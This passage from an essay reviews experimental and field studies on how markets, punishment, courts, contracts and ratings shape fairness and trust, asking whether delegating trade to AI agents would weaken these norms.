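In models of how norms decay, people first become less willing to refuse unfair offers, and offers fall only later. The 2010 study links markets to offers but does not support the idea that trading keeps people willing to refuse unfair ones. The claim that delegation will weaken enforcement therefore needs other evidence.

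Henrich and colleagues attribute the effect of community size to reputation. In a village, people can stop helping a cheat, much as in the shunning model, and everyone soon knows why. They don't need to give up something of their own to hurt the cheat, and doing so can start a cycle of reprisals. On Yasawa, people gave fairly and hardly ever paid to punish. News about a cheat spreads less easily in a large community, so other people have to punish the cheat at a loss to themselves.

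People may follow the rules of daily life even in an anonymous game because they partly internalise what they do and see every day, and bring the resulting motives and expectations with them. This explanation comes close to the practice hypothesis, but it leaves open how long the motives would last if the daily routine stopped.

Another limitation of the calorie measure is that it records where food comes from but does not record who agreed the price. A family in Missouri that buys all its food at a supermarket scores 100 without ever haggling, and would still score 100 if an AI agent did the shopping. The study also gave everyone in a community the same average score, so its results concern life in a place that depends on markets, which delegation would change little. They provide little evidence about the personal experience of bargaining that people would lose by delegating.

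### People who punish the generous

Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, found that in some places punishment does not protect fairness. They ran the same public goods game with 1,120 students in 16 cities, from Boston to Muscat. They chose students because they are similar in age and class everywhere, which makes the results easier to compare across cities.

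Each group had four players with 20 tokens apiece, and the payoffs were the same as in the earlier example. The same group played ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. In the rounds with punishment, players saw what the others had contributed and could then assign each of them up to ten deduction points. Each point took one token from the punisher and three from the target, and nobody learned who had punished them.

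Students in every city punished people who had contributed less than they had, and to a fairly similar degree. The cities differed in *antisocial punishment*, the punishment of someone who contributed at least as much as the punisher. It was rare in Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham, but in Muscat and Athens, players punished generous contributors about as hard as free riders.

The effect on cooperation was large. Average contributions, out of 20 tokens, were as follows in eight of the cities:

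| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Without punishment, Melbourne had the lowest contributions of all 16 cities, but contributions there nearly tripled when players could punish each other. In Athens, the option to punish did not raise contributions, and players still had to pay for the punishment points they assigned. People contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment (rank correlation −0.90). Free riders in those cities also responded less to punishment. They had less reason to contribute more if contributing could get them punished too.

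Revenge explains part of the punishment of high contributors. Players who had lost tokens in one round tended to punish more high contributors in the next, presumably because they guessed that these people had punished them. Herrmann and colleagues list other possible motives, including a wish to end up ahead of others, irritation with people who make others look bad, and distrust of people outside one's own circle. The experiment could not separate these motives.

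Antisocial punishment was heavier in societies where people were more tolerant of cheating and where the rule of law was weaker. Tolerance of cheating was measured with the World Values Survey, which asks people how justifiable it is to evade taxes, claim benefits dishonestly or dodge fares. The rule-of-law index covered courts, police and the enforcement of contracts. Societies with stricter civic norms against such cheating also punished free riders more harshly, but the rule of law had no clear relationship with that punishment.

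According to National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders*, Herbert Gintis linked the pattern to democracy in a commentary, since six of the countries with the least antisocial punishment score highly on civil liberties and press freedom. The article points to China as an exception, because participants in Chengdu cooperated well and did little antisocial punishment.

Students in all 16 cities presumably buy nearly all their food, so the calorie measure would barely distinguish the cities. Yet the most cooperative group contributed three times as much as the least when punishment was available. Dependence on markets is evidently not enough to make people use punishment well, so a fall in punishment would not always be a loss. If delegation led people to sanction each other less, Boston would have much more to lose than Athens, a difference that would not show up in a count of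 how often people punish.

### Do markets cause the fairness?

The 2010 study had more than 2,000 participants, but its comparison of market integration rests on 15 populations, so one population can change the result. When Henrich and colleagues left out the Tsimane, the link between integration and ultimatum offers weakened and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.13). They tried this because some Tsimane players had heard the instructions late in the day and gone home before playing, and others had played on a Sunday straight after church. They argue that talking overnight or attending church would normally raise offers, while the Tsimane made low ones. Their main results for the other games held up without the Tsimane.

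The team chose its sites partly by opportunity, since it needed experienced fieldworkers who already knew a community and were free to go. After the strange results from the Au, the team deliberately added the Sursurunga, a second New Guinea society with similar customs. Both societies buy little of their food, and including them made the hypothesized link between markets and fairness harder to find.

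A harder problem is separating the effect of markets from that of the institutions that usually accompany them. In the first project, the market ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with how often people dealt anonymously and 0.91 with political complexity. The later study could adjust for community size, religion and wealth, but the researchers had looked for sites that differed both in markets and in supporting institutions such as the rule of law, and the two tend to go together. Accra, for example, has courts and police as well as shops. The institutions may therefore explain the fairness attributed to markets, and Herrmann and colleagues' results give some reason to take that explanation seriously. If reliable courts make people fair to strangers, delegating shopping to AI agents should not reduce that fairness, because the courts would still be there.

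The comparisons also do not show whether social structure shaped people's offers or the reverse. Writing about the first project, Henrich and colleagues say they have "no way of knowing" the direction of cause.

Some critics doubt that the games measure fairness at all. They suspect that selfish players act fairly because they don't fully trust that their choices are anonymous. Henrich and colleagues answer three versions of this objection.

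Outside New Guinea, people from small communities were generally the least generous. This is evidence against one explanation, that people behave well because they are used to being watched. If that were right, people from small communities should be the most generous, because they seldom deal with anyone anonymously.

Another version of the objection is that people in small communities may punish less because they fear that word will get out and others will think them aggressive. The researchers reply that such a fear would reflect a local rule about punishing, and that people elsewhere might punish harder to look tough. They also tried the game with American students from a single small dormitory, who punished about as much as students usually do, although this was not a tightly controlled comparison. The reply is reasonable, but it implies that behaviour in the game may partly reflect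 worry about how others will see it. Low punishment in a village therefore does not mean that the villagers tolerate unfairness, since they may deal with it in ways the game does not offer.

The remaining possibility is that players want to impress the experimenter. American students give much less in dictator games when even the experimenter cannot tell who gave what. The team ran such games in four of its populations. Hiding players' choices from the experimenter made no measurable difference among the Orma and the Samburu, another herding people in Kenya. It had some effect among the Sanquianga, a fishing people in Colombia, and a smaller effect on American adults than on students. In Colombia and the United States, the experimenters came from the players' own country, and people may care more about the opinion of someone they see as one of their own. Outsiders ran most of the project's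 games. Wanting to look good may have raised some offers, but it would explain the main result only if it grew with market integration.

Another difficulty is that similar offers can reflect different norms. One player may see an even split as a fair price, another as a share of meat and a third as a contribution to the school roof. Henrich and colleagues accept this and rely on it, since they think people bring everyday rules into the game. The Au bought only 1 per cent of their food but still made high offers, quite possibly for reasons that have little to do with fairness. Their average offer was 43 per cent and the Orma's was 44, so a comparison of averages makes the two groups look nearly the same even though their reasons may differ.

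Finally, the relevant unit of comparison may be smaller than a society. Lamba and Mace (2011) found large differences in cooperation between communities of one small-scale society. If villages that share a language and a way of life differ that much, researchers who study only one village per society may mistake a local peculiarity for an effect of markets. Henrich, Richerson and colleagues (2012) replied that this finding extended their earlier work without contradicting it, and that Lamba and Mace had misrepresented its claims.

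They had reported such differences themselves. In the first project, Hadza in the largest camp offered 40 per cent on average and those in smaller camps 27 per cent. That 13-point gap within a single foraging people is about as large as the one the 2010 estimates imply between communities that buy all of their food and communities that buy none. Such variation is still a problem for the market result, because researchers generally tried to run the dictator and ultimatum games in a single village at each site.

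Later research on foragers also suggests that the immediate group influences cooperation. *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter-gatherer cooperation* (Smith, Dyble and colleagues, 2016) used games and actual gifts to study the Agta of the Philippines, and linked cooperation to the stability of camp membership. Later work among the Hadza found that contributions to a public goods game varied widely between camps but little within them. People also tended to have ties with others who gave similar amounts.

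Hadza camps move several times a year and their members come and go, so similar fairness among campmates could arise in two ways. People may adjust to whoever they are living with, or they may seek out others who are already like them. If they adjust, their fairness depends heavily on their current neighbours, and it could change quickly once most of those neighbours stopped bargaining for themselves. If they seek out similar people, they carry their habits from camp to camp, and those habits might outlast a change in how people trade.

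## Studies of whether markets change how people treat strangers

A town with a market usually also has more money, more strangers passing through and a police station. Any of these might explain why people in market societies divide money more evenly. The comparison of 15 populations could not separate these factors, and delegating exchange to AI agents would leave most of them in place.

Montesquieu thought that commerce softened people's manners, an idea known as the *doux commerce* ("gentle commerce") thesis, while Marx and Veblen thought it bred envy and corruption. Modern field studies mostly find that people who live with markets treat strangers better, but a well-known laboratory experiment found that people in a market did harm that many others refused to do when deciding alone.

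### Neighbours with different livelihoods

Comparing people within one village avoids many of the problems of comparing societies, because villagers share the same police, shops and neighbours. *Market Participation and Moral Decision-Making* (Agneman and Chevrot-Bianco, 2023) makes this comparison with 543 people in 13 villages in Greenland, where some villagers live in the traditional subsistence economy and others take part in the market economy.

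*The Invisible Hand Increases Trust, Cooperation, and Universal Moral Action* (2022), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, describes a game researchers used in which players roll a die in private and report the number, earning more for higher reports. Nobody can catch an individual liar, but honest reports of an ordinary die average about 3.5, so a large group that averages 4.5 almost certainly includes some liars. In some versions, a high report costs another person money, either a fellow villager or an outsider.

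Agneman (2020), in *Essays on the Political Economy of Development*, summarises an earlier version of the study. Overall, participants cheated outsiders but not their own group, and this difference came entirely from people in the traditional economy.

The first cross-cultural project had found that wage workers in most places made much the same offers as their neighbours. This is compatible with the Greenland result, because those offers went to people from the player's own community, and the Greenland study also found no cheating within the community. A researcher who only has villagers play with each other could miss an effect of markets on how they treat outsiders.

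The Greenlanders were not randomly assigned to their livelihoods, however, so people already at ease with outsiders may be more likely to take up work that involves them. Comparing people within the same village cannot rule this out.

Baldassarri (2020), in *Market integration accounts for local variation in generalized altruism*, looked for a similar pattern within a rich country. Researchers dropped 5,980 stamped, addressed letters in 188 Italian communities and counted how many arrived. Posting a stranger's letter takes a little effort and earns nothing, and passers-by did not know anyone was studying them. They posted about 38 per cent of the letters in the north and 18 per cent in the south. They posted letters addressed to Italian names and to Mohamed Hassan at similar rates (29.6 and 30.4 per cent), but posted only 5.8 per cent of those addressed to members of parliament.

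The share of food that people buy is no use as a measure of market integration in Italy, where practically everyone buys their food. Baldassarri used five substitutes:

- regional economic growth between 1871 and 1951
- the presence of an industrial district, a cluster of small specialised firms
- the share of people in the workforce
- women's share of the workforce
- the ratio of private to public employment

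After adjustment for broad region, all the factors except women's share predicted higher return rates. Women's share did so only where many people were in work. Standard measures of social capital, such as the number of local associations, did not predict higher return rates.

Baldassarri says that the design cannot establish cause. The measures mostly describe jobs and industrial history and have little to do with bargaining. For example, a machinist in a northern industrial district may haggle far less than a stallholder in Naples.

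*Was Banfield right* (Aassve, 2021) found a much smaller gap between north and south. In an online experiment with a representative sample, players did not know which part of Italy their partners came from. Northerners were more trustworthy, but southerners were statistically similar to them in cooperation, trust and altruism. The results may differ because whether someone posts a lost letter depends partly on the street where they find it and on what people there usually do, and an online game has no such setting. If so, some of the kindness in Baldassarri's data depends more on the place than on the people in it, and a newcomer might soon pick it up or lose it.

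### Markets that grew out of army camps

Rustagi (2024), in *Market Exposure, Civic Values, and Rules*, studied marketplaces whose locations had been chosen with little regard to trade. The Arsi Oromo, who herd livestock in the mountains of southern Ethiopia, had no trading towns until the late nineteenth century. Then Menelik, who became emperor in 1889, conquered them and built camps on high ground that his soldiers could defend. The soldiers and their families gave the Arsi someone to trade with. After Menelik died in 1913, the camps lost their military purpose and became marketplaces.

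The herders now live between one and five hours' walk from a livestock market, with no roads to shorten the trip. Since Menelik chose the sites for defence, there is little reason to think that the Arsi who lived nearby were already more cooperative. Rustagi compared people from the same clan who use the same market but live at different distances from it. Near and distant groups were similar in size, schooling and inequality, and elders reported that households rarely moved between groups.

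720 people from 52 groups played a public goods game in pairs. Each player had 6 birr, and a pair's combined winnings averaged about two days' wages. Each birr a player contributed returned 0.75 to that player and 0.75 to the partner. Players also said how much they would contribute for each amount their partner might contribute. A *conditional cooperator* gives more when the partner gives more, whereas a free rider always gives nothing. Rustagi scored each player's conditional cooperation, with 1 for someone whose contributions rose consistently with the partner's and 0 for a free rider.

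Outside the game, he also recorded forest patrols and grazing bans. Each group manages a forest, and its members take turns patrolling it to keep outsiders from using it. Patrolling is a good real-life test of second-order free riding because it takes hours of walking and benefits everyone, but nobody checks who does their share. Some groups also ban grazing for part of the year so that young trees can grow.

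Herders closer to a livestock market did more of all three. Rustagi then repeated the analysis with the distance to a different set of markets, which mainly sell things like metal pots, rubber boots and cloth. The table gives the estimated change for each extra hour's walk:

| Outcome, with its average | Livestock market | Market for pots, boots and cloth |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperation score (0.50) | −0.18 | +0.04 |
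| Hours of forest patrol a month (27.8) | −5.6 | +3.4 |
| Months of grazing ban a year (1.5) | −0.7 | +0.4 |

The small rise in the cooperation score is indistinguishable from zero. The other two increases are statistically significant and have no obvious explanation, but they do not suggest that living near a pot market makes people more public-spirited.

### Buying a cow from someone who might be lying

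Rustagi's explanation is that a buyer can inspect a pot but cannot tell whether a cow is sick, while the seller usually knows. No vet examines the animals, hardly anyone would take such a dispute to the police, and a buyer who returns a week later has to find the seller among thousands of people. Some herders laughed when Rustagi asked about finding the seller and getting the money back. Trade in these markets therefore works only if many sellers resist the temptation to cheat.

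This comparison largely separates the effects of different parts of market life. People who live near pot markets are also better off and visit them more often, so if wealth or contact with outsiders produced the cooperation, it should appear near both kinds of market. The cooperation also does not depend on reliable courts, which the herders lack. Mixing with strangers does not seem to be enough either. The livestock markets run for two days, with animals traded on the first and other goods on the second. Frequent visits on the first day, but not the second, went with more cooperation and patrolling, though visits on either day predicted grazing rules.

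The herders farthest from the markets seldom trade animals with strangers. They sell to people they will meet again at weddings and funerals, so a seller who cheats loses customers and invitations. Bowles had argued that repeated dealings like these encourage good behaviour and that brief, impersonal ones may discourage it. Rustagi found that the people who relied on repeated dealings were less cooperative in an anonymous game. Both can be right, because people who are honest with their neighbours for fear of losing them may never need the habit of being honest without that fear.

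Herders near the markets rely on sanctions as well as conscience. When two Arsi strangers meet, they ask about each other's clan, and after a bad sale the buyer can refuse to deal with anyone from the seller's clan. This sanction falls mostly on people who did nothing wrong, and it works only if buyers know whom they are dealing with. An agent that traded without revealing its owner's connections would make the sanction impossible.

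The evidence for this explanation has weaknesses. Nobody knows why the pot markets are where they are, and herders choose which day to attend. Rustagi's group discussions included the leading question "Does market exchange teach you not to cheat?", so the agreement of groups near livestock markets is weaker evidence than the game results.

Distance to market had about the same effect on younger and older people, although the older ones had been going to market for longer. It also had similar effects on men and women, even though women move when they marry. Rustagi takes this as indirect evidence that people learn the norms from their community. The similarity across ages fits poorly with the practice hypothesis. If the habit came mainly from a person's own trading, it should have grown stronger over decades, unless a few years are enough to form it.

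### Trade in old stories

Habits that trade rewards might become part of a society's culture as parents pass them on over centuries. Enke (2023), in *Market exposure and human morality*, looked for signs of this in the traditional stories of 943 pre-industrial societies, using a folklorist's catalogue of 2,564 story elements. For each society, he measured how many of 30 ideas related to trade or money, such as profit, appeared in its stories. He did the same for ideas about helping, trust and moral emotions such as guilt. To measure *universalism*, he compared impersonal values such as justice and tolerance with values tied to a group, such as family and obedience.

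Societies with more trade in their stories also scored higher on all four measures. An increase of one standard deviation in the trade measure went with increases of 0.29 standard deviations in helping, 0.41 in trust, 0.40 in universalism and 0.44 in moral emotions. The pattern held even among societies less than 100 kilometres apart.

Fair-minded societies might have attracted more trade. Enke therefore predicted each society's level of trade from two circumstances that encourage trade and that people are unlikely to have chosen for moral reasons. These were living near an ancient trade route and living among varied landscapes, where neighbours produce different things and have more to exchange. Predicted trade was also correlated with the moral measures. For trust, the estimate became too imprecise to be useful when he compared only societies within the same modern country.

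This method works only if trade routes and landscapes affected morals through trade alone. But merchants also carried religions and stories, and Enke's moral measures all correlate with belief in a god who judges people's conduct. Missionaries who used the same roads may have caused some of the effect he attributes to trade. Counting words is also crude, because a tale about a merchant ruined by his greed could raise the trade measure as much as one about a merchant rewarded for his honesty.

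Enke also tested whether courts or general modernisation could explain the pattern. Trade still predicted all four moral measures after adjustment for how often law and politics appeared in the stories. Stories with more about legal and political institutions, or about education, had less universalism. This is some evidence against both explanations, though mentions of judges in folk tales are weak evidence of how good real judges were.

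The 2023 article leaves open whether people learned from trading or from the institutions that came with it. Enke, in a 2025 piece for the IMF, puts more weight on dealings with strangers. Rustagi's result is more specific, because people at the pot markets also dealt with strangers.

### A randomised trial of market access

None of these researchers decided who would trade, but Jaravel, Ngoma and colleagues (2022), in *Markets and the Making of 'Modern' Sensibilities*, planned a study that would come much closer to doing so. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, a local organisation offers people in randomly chosen villages a weekly motorbike taxi to the largest market in Kananga, where they can buy and sell. The researchers planned to interview 1,800 people in 300 villages to learn whether market access makes people more trusting and trustworthy, more self-interested and detached from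 their communities, or more inclined to feel poor (Jaravel and colleagues, 2023). The trial's registry entry, last updated in January 2023, contains no results.

Random assignment would address the concern that fair-minded villages attract trade, but it would not show which part of going to market matters, because the taxi brings income, new goods, city life and bargaining all at once. To test the effects of delegation, a trial would need another group of villages whose residents stayed at home but received the same goods and sold the same crops through an agent.

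### Selling the life of a mouse

Falk and Szech (2013) ran the best-known experiment with the opposite result. Participants could take €10 and let a laboratory mouse die, or give up the money and save it. When they decided alone, 45.9 per cent took the money. In a market where buyers and sellers bargained over money they would receive only if the mouse died, 75.9 per cent were willing to trade for €10 or less. Prices also fell as trading went on. Falk and Szech concluded that markets tend to erode moral values.

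A market might have this effect because each trader shares the blame with a partner and can see others trading. But the traders also had several rounds, while people who decided alone chose only once. Someone with a one in ten chance of giving in each round has about a 65 per cent chance of giving in at least once in ten rounds, with or without a market. Rustagi summarises Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020) as concluding that repeated play caused the result. Repeated play here means facing the same temptation several times, not dealing with the same partner again as the distant herders do.

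A market could still make it easier to do harm in ways this experiment could not detect. Each of Falk and Szech's participants could trade at most one mouse, so anyone who refused to trade had a fair chance of saving one. Most real traders can sell as much as they like. Suppose there are ten buyers for a harmful item, and nine of ten sellers refuse to sell it. If each seller can sell only one, then one item is sold. If the tenth seller can supply all ten buyers, the nine refusals prevent nothing. The nine can then truthfully say that somebody else would make the sale anyway, and they may start to think they might as well take the money.

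Riehm, Fugger and colleagues (2020) gave a large and varied sample of Germans the chance to make trades that would harm people outside the market, and most refused. However, a significant share of buyers and sellers based their decision to enter the market on what others decided. Such people would behave well or badly depending on what most others did, much as conformity works in Henrich and Boyd's model.

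These experiments measure whether people in markets ignore harm to outsiders, which is different from a norm of fairness between buyer and seller. The mouse is not a party to the bargain, so a buyer and a seller could split the gain from its death equally and each think the other had been fair. The results therefore give little reason to expect people in markets to cheat each other.

### Paying online workers by contest

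In *Markets and morality*, Chen and Reinhart randomly assigned people to different kinds of pay. In May 2009 they hired 180 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to copy out paragraphs of Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* translated into Tagalog, a language they did not speak. For the last three paragraphs, half the workers earned 10 cents per paragraph. The others competed in groups of three, in which the most accurate worker earned 30 cents per paragraph and the other two earned nothing, so the average pay was the same.

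Afterwards, each worker answered one version of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Some judged whether it was permissible to divert the trolley onto a track where it would kill one person, and 83 per cent in both groups said yes. Others judged whether it was permissible to push a large man into its path, and 47 per cent of those on fixed rates said yes, compared with about 14 per cent of those in the contest.

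Much of the gap between the contest and fixed-rate workers may come from the fixed-rate group, so it is not clear evidence that competition made people more reluctant to use someone as a means. In a separate group that answered after copying a single paragraph, between 21 and 25 per cent would have pushed the man, and the fixed-rate workers were farther from that figure than the contest workers. Some of the gap may also be chance, since only 93 workers answered this version in the main experiment.

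Contest workers also donated to charity less often (41 per cent against 51 per cent), though without adjusting for workers' backgrounds, a difference of this size could easily be due to chance. Contest workers decided whether to donate before they knew if they had won, and 54 per cent of the eventual winners donated, compared with 32 per cent of the eventual losers.

Chen and Reinhart report that the contest's effect on the trolley answers reversed in richer countries, but their simplest estimates suggest that the effect fades with income and give little evidence that it reverses. In a country as poor as India was then, the contest made workers about 30 percentage points less likely to choose killing one person to save five. At the income of the United States, the estimated effect was about zero. It would have changed direction only at an average income of roughly $70,000 a head, well above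 the US figure at the time. Chen and Reinhart acknowledge that countries also differ in much more than income.

This kind of contest has little in common with a market for bikes or cows, because the workers never met their rivals, agreed a price or had a chance to cheat anyone. Both groups sold their labour through the same website, so the experiment compares two ways of paying for work, not people inside and outside a market. The results may provide some evidence about competitive pressure, but they provide almost none about bargaining.

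The session took about 34 minutes, and Chen and Reinhart compare it to *priming*, in which a brief experience puts people in a certain frame of mind. They do not know whether market experience has lasting effects once someone has left the market, which is close to the question that delegation raises.

### Years of trading and a single trade

Most of these findings can be true together. Rustagi and Enke studied habits that formed over generations, and Agneman and Chevrot-Bianco compared people with settled ways of making a living, while Falk and Szech observed behavior within a single session. A herder who grew up near a cattle market might never lie when selling a cow, but still join a profitable trade that pollutes a river because everyone else has joined it.

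The studies also measure different kinds of good behaviour. The Greenlanders could lie for money, the Italians could do a stranger a favour, and the Arsi could match a partner's contribution. None of these three studies measured whether people refuse unfair offers, though Rustagi comes closest, with patrols and the exclusion of a cheat's clan. This is a serious gap for the models in which norms first decay when people stop refusing such offers. The field evidence makes it more plausible that market life leads people to treat a wider circle of others honestly, but the link between trading and the willingness to punish remains almost untested.

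Wealth and enforced law look like the weakest of the possible causes. Rustagi found no benefit near pot markets, even though those areas were more prosperous, and he found strong cooperation where courts hardly mattered. His evidence comes from one region of Ethiopia, however, and doesn't overturn the earlier finding that students in countries with a strong rule of law do less antisocial punishment. Courts may do a good deal to stop people from punishing those who cooperate without doing much to make people honest.

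### If the goods still arrive

Suppose a household keeps buying everything it buys now, but its AI agent does all the trading. If wealth is what makes people fair to strangers, this change would not reduce their fairness, and better prices might even increase it. Fairness would also not fall if its cause is reliable law, provided that the law covers agents' bargains as well as people's own.

If regular contact with strangers is the cause, the effect of delegation depends on where that contact takes place. Baldassarri's measures mostly concern work, and the Greenland study compared people with different livelihoods. Someone who delegates shopping to an AI agent but still spends the day with customers and colleagues would keep most of this contact. Delegating a job in sales or purchasing would remove far more of it.

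Rustagi's explanation implies that the type of purchase matters. Buyers who have an agent order tinned tomatoes lose no practice in trusting people, because they already know what is in the tin. Used cars, building work and second-hand bikes are more like cows, because buyers can't be as sure what they are getting. Delegating these purchases would still leave some of the experience of trust. If the latch on Celine's bike fails a week after the sale, Rowan is still stuck with it. Celine still has to decide whether to tell her agent about the latch, so she can still be honest or dishonest, but she no longer has to look at the buyer while she decides.

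If communities pass these norms on, any loss might appear only in the next generation, as it would if people had internalised them. If markets mainly tempt people to ignore harm to others, delegating trades to AI agents might remove some of that temptation, or it might give people another party to blame.

None of these studies followed people who used to trade and then stopped. Researchers could test the effect of stopping in the Arsi markets, without any software, by comparing herders who take their own animals to market with herders from the same settlement who used to go and now send a relative.

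## Experiments on handing enforcement to contracts, rules and ratings

People relied on contracts, rules and ratings to help them judge each other and enforce deals long before AI agents existed. An Arsi herder buying a cow has to judge the seller unaided. A buyer in a country with good courts can sue if the cow is sick, and a buyer on eBay can look up the seller's ratings. Both buyers still decide what to buy and how much to pay, so they delegate less than someone who uses an AI agent. But these tools are the nearest precedent, and researchers have tested their effects directly. In a typical experiment, participants deal with each other under some form of enforcement and then play a game without it.

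### What traders learn about each other

*Market Institutions and the Evolution of Culture* compares a laboratory market in which every agreed contract took effect automatically with one in which traders could break their agreements. Generalised trust was the same in both, but traders who had been free to break agreements later showed less trust in people they had fallen out with and returned more to people they were on good terms with. Traders from the enforced market treated everyone more or less alike.

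Because nobody could break a promise under automatic enforcement, people did not learn who would keep one. They lost information about particular people rather than a norm, and they did not become suspicious of strangers.

The freedom to cheat may not be enough for people to learn whom to trust. *Market interactions, trust and reciprocity* (Choi and Storr, 2020) reports an experiment with two markets. Traders could break agreements in both, but in one they had more opportunity to get to know each other. Afterwards, each trader played a trust game with everyone on the other side of the market. In the more personal market, people trusted partners who had mostly kept their word more than partners who had mostly broken it. In the impersonal market, they treated both kinds of partner the same, even though traders there had broken more agreements.

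### When courts work half the time

Bohnet, Frey and Huck (2001), in *More Order with Less Law*, asked whether people become more honest or less when contracts are hard to enforce. They had 154 participants at Berkeley and Harvard play a contract game for nine rounds. The first player could stay out, which gave both players 50 cents, or offer a contract. If the second player honoured it, each earned $1.50. If the second player broke it, a draw of cards decided whether it was enforced. The first player still received $1.50 and the second $1.20 if it was, but the first player got only 20 cents and the second $2.50 if it wasn't.

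These payoffs give the following averages when the second player breaks the contract:

| Chance of enforcement | First player (50 cents for staying out) | Second player ($1.50 for honouring) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.33 | $2.37 |
| 50% | $0.85 | $1.85 |
| 90% | $1.37 | $1.33 |

At 90 per cent enforcement, cheating earns less than honouring the contract. At 50 per cent, cheating earns more, but the first player still does better by dealing with someone sure to cheat than by staying out, and so has no reason to care whether a partner is honest. At 10 per cent, dealing with a cheat loses money, so a careful first player offers contracts only to people who seem trustworthy. Bohnet and colleagues assume that whichever character earns more becomes more common. Honesty therefore disappears under medium enforcement, because cheats get as many contracts as honest players and earn more from each,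 but it spreads under weak enforcement, because cheats get no contracts.

Each group played three rounds at one of the three levels and then six rounds under weak enforcement, at 10 per cent. At the medium level, first players offered 78 of 84 possible contracts, and second players honoured 25 of them. In the sessions where partners changed every round, the share of contracts honoured rose from 41 per cent to 77 per cent over the six rounds of weak enforcement. Of the 69 second players in those sessions, 33 switched from breaking contracts to honouring them and never switched back.

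Weaker enforcement did not increase trade, however. Even in the last round, about half of the first players declined to make a deal, so only 38 per cent of possible deals ended well, compared with 86 per cent under strong enforcement.

The session that began with strong enforcement comes closest to showing what happens when people lose a protection they have relied on. In the first round after the change, nine of 14 first players still offered contracts, and seven of the nine second players broke them. By the last round, ten offered contracts and eight of their partners honoured them. This was a single session of 28 people, but it suggests that people can keep trusting for a while after it stops being safe, and can adjust within minutes.

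The model does not fully explain the rise in honesty. First players learned only how many contracts the whole group had honoured, not how their next partner had behaved, so they could not favour honest partners. By the model's logic, honesty should not have been profitable. Second players may have noticed that cheating was driving first players away. But honesty was highest in the last round, when they had no future business to lose, so some may have been reluctant to cheat someone who had trusted them with so little protection.

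### Taking away contracts and ratings

Contracts may also change how people explain each other's good behaviour. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Doing Away with Lawyers* gives the example of two companies that agree not to use a cheap but polluting process. If they rely on each other's word and both comply, their chief executives gradually come to trust each other. If they sign a contract instead, each assumes that the other complies only because of the contract.

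*Do Reputation Systems Undermine Trust?* (Kuwabara, 2015) describes a 2002 experiment by Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan in which participants played several rounds with the same anonymous partner under either binding or non-binding contracts. Binding contracts secured cooperation but undermined trust once they were removed. Non-binding contracts kept cooperation fairly high without undermining trust. Because participants kept the same partner, the experiment concerns trust in one person more than generalised trust.

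Kuwabara's own experiments measured trust in strangers. In the first, 101 students acted as clients, hiring "agents" online over several days. Each client had 10 points per round and could spend any number of them on hours of service. Good service tripled the points spent, and poor service halved them. One group had no protection. A second had contracts that fined an agent 10 points for poor service, with a 90 per cent chance of enforcement. A third dealt with the same agent each time, and a fourth saw agents' ratings and rated them. The agents were a computer program that always gave good service, so every client had equally honest partners.

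After eight rounds, all clients moved to a market of strangers with no protection. Clients who had used contracts had spent nearly all their points before the move, but afterward they spent significantly less than clients who had never had protection (p = 0.006). Those who had dealt with a single agent spent about the same as the unprotected group. Those who had used ratings bought about 1.6 more hours than the unprotected group, out of a possible ten.

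In a second experiment, 83 students played the agents and decided how much good service to give. Trustworthiness also fell furthest after contracts, though the difference from the unprotected group could be due to chance (p = 0.078). Ratings appeared to make people more honest only when Kuwabara compared them with certain rounds of the unprotected group. He concludes that ratings at least limit the fall in trustworthiness.

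The contract group might have become wary simply because it lost the most protection. Kuwabara therefore weakened the contracts to a 50 per cent chance of enforcement, which brought trust to the same level as with ratings. After the protection ended, the ratings group was again more trusting and more trustworthy than the contract group. Participants who had played clients also answered survey questions, on a seven-point scale, about whether most people are honest and kind. The ratings group averaged 5.0 and the contract group 4.1. This version had no unprotected group, so it cannot show whether ratings raised trust or contracts lowered it.

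Results with real partners are less encouraging for ratings. Kuwabara reports that in a 2004 experiment by Bohnet and Huck, trust fell back to the ordinary level once the ratings were gone. Cooperation in that experiment had rarely passed 50 per cent, perhaps because each rating covered only the previous round. A rating system may change how people treat others outside it only after they have seen it work well.

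Kuwabara also recruited eBay users for a trust game. Those with more positive feedback were more trusting and trustworthy, but only if he had asked them to report and think about their scores just before playing. Among users who played before being asked about their scores, feedback made no detectable difference. If being rated built a lasting habit of trust, that habit should have appeared without a reminder.

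### Habits that carry over

In *Habits of Virtue*, Peysakhovich and Rand (2016) tested whether people who get used to cooperating under one set of rules keep cooperating when the rules no longer reward it, an idea related to the practice hypothesis. They used the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. Each player earned 4 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 5 or 6 and the cooperator earned nothing.

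Some participants had a seven in eight chance of playing another round with the same partner, who could retaliate, so cooperating was more profitable. The rest had a one in eight chance, which made defecting more profitable. After less than 20 minutes, everyone moved on to anonymous games played only once. The first group gave 22.7 per cent of their money in the dictator game, compared with 9.5 per cent for the others. They also returned more in the trust game (33.7 per cent against 22.1) and expected others to return more.

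Changed expectations of how others would play cannot explain the difference in dictator gifts, but players might still have been rewarding or punishing people from the earlier game. Peysakhovich and Rand ruled this out in an online experiment in which 237 people gave to recipients who had not played the earlier game. The gifts still differed, at 27.4 and 16.5 per cent.

The effect was strong among people who got at least one of three puzzles with tempting but incorrect answers wrong, and almost absent among those who got all three right. This fits the idea that people were following a habit, which those who stop to think can override. But the experiment had no group without earlier practice, so we can't tell whether the cooperative setting made people kinder, the uncooperative one made them meaner, or both.

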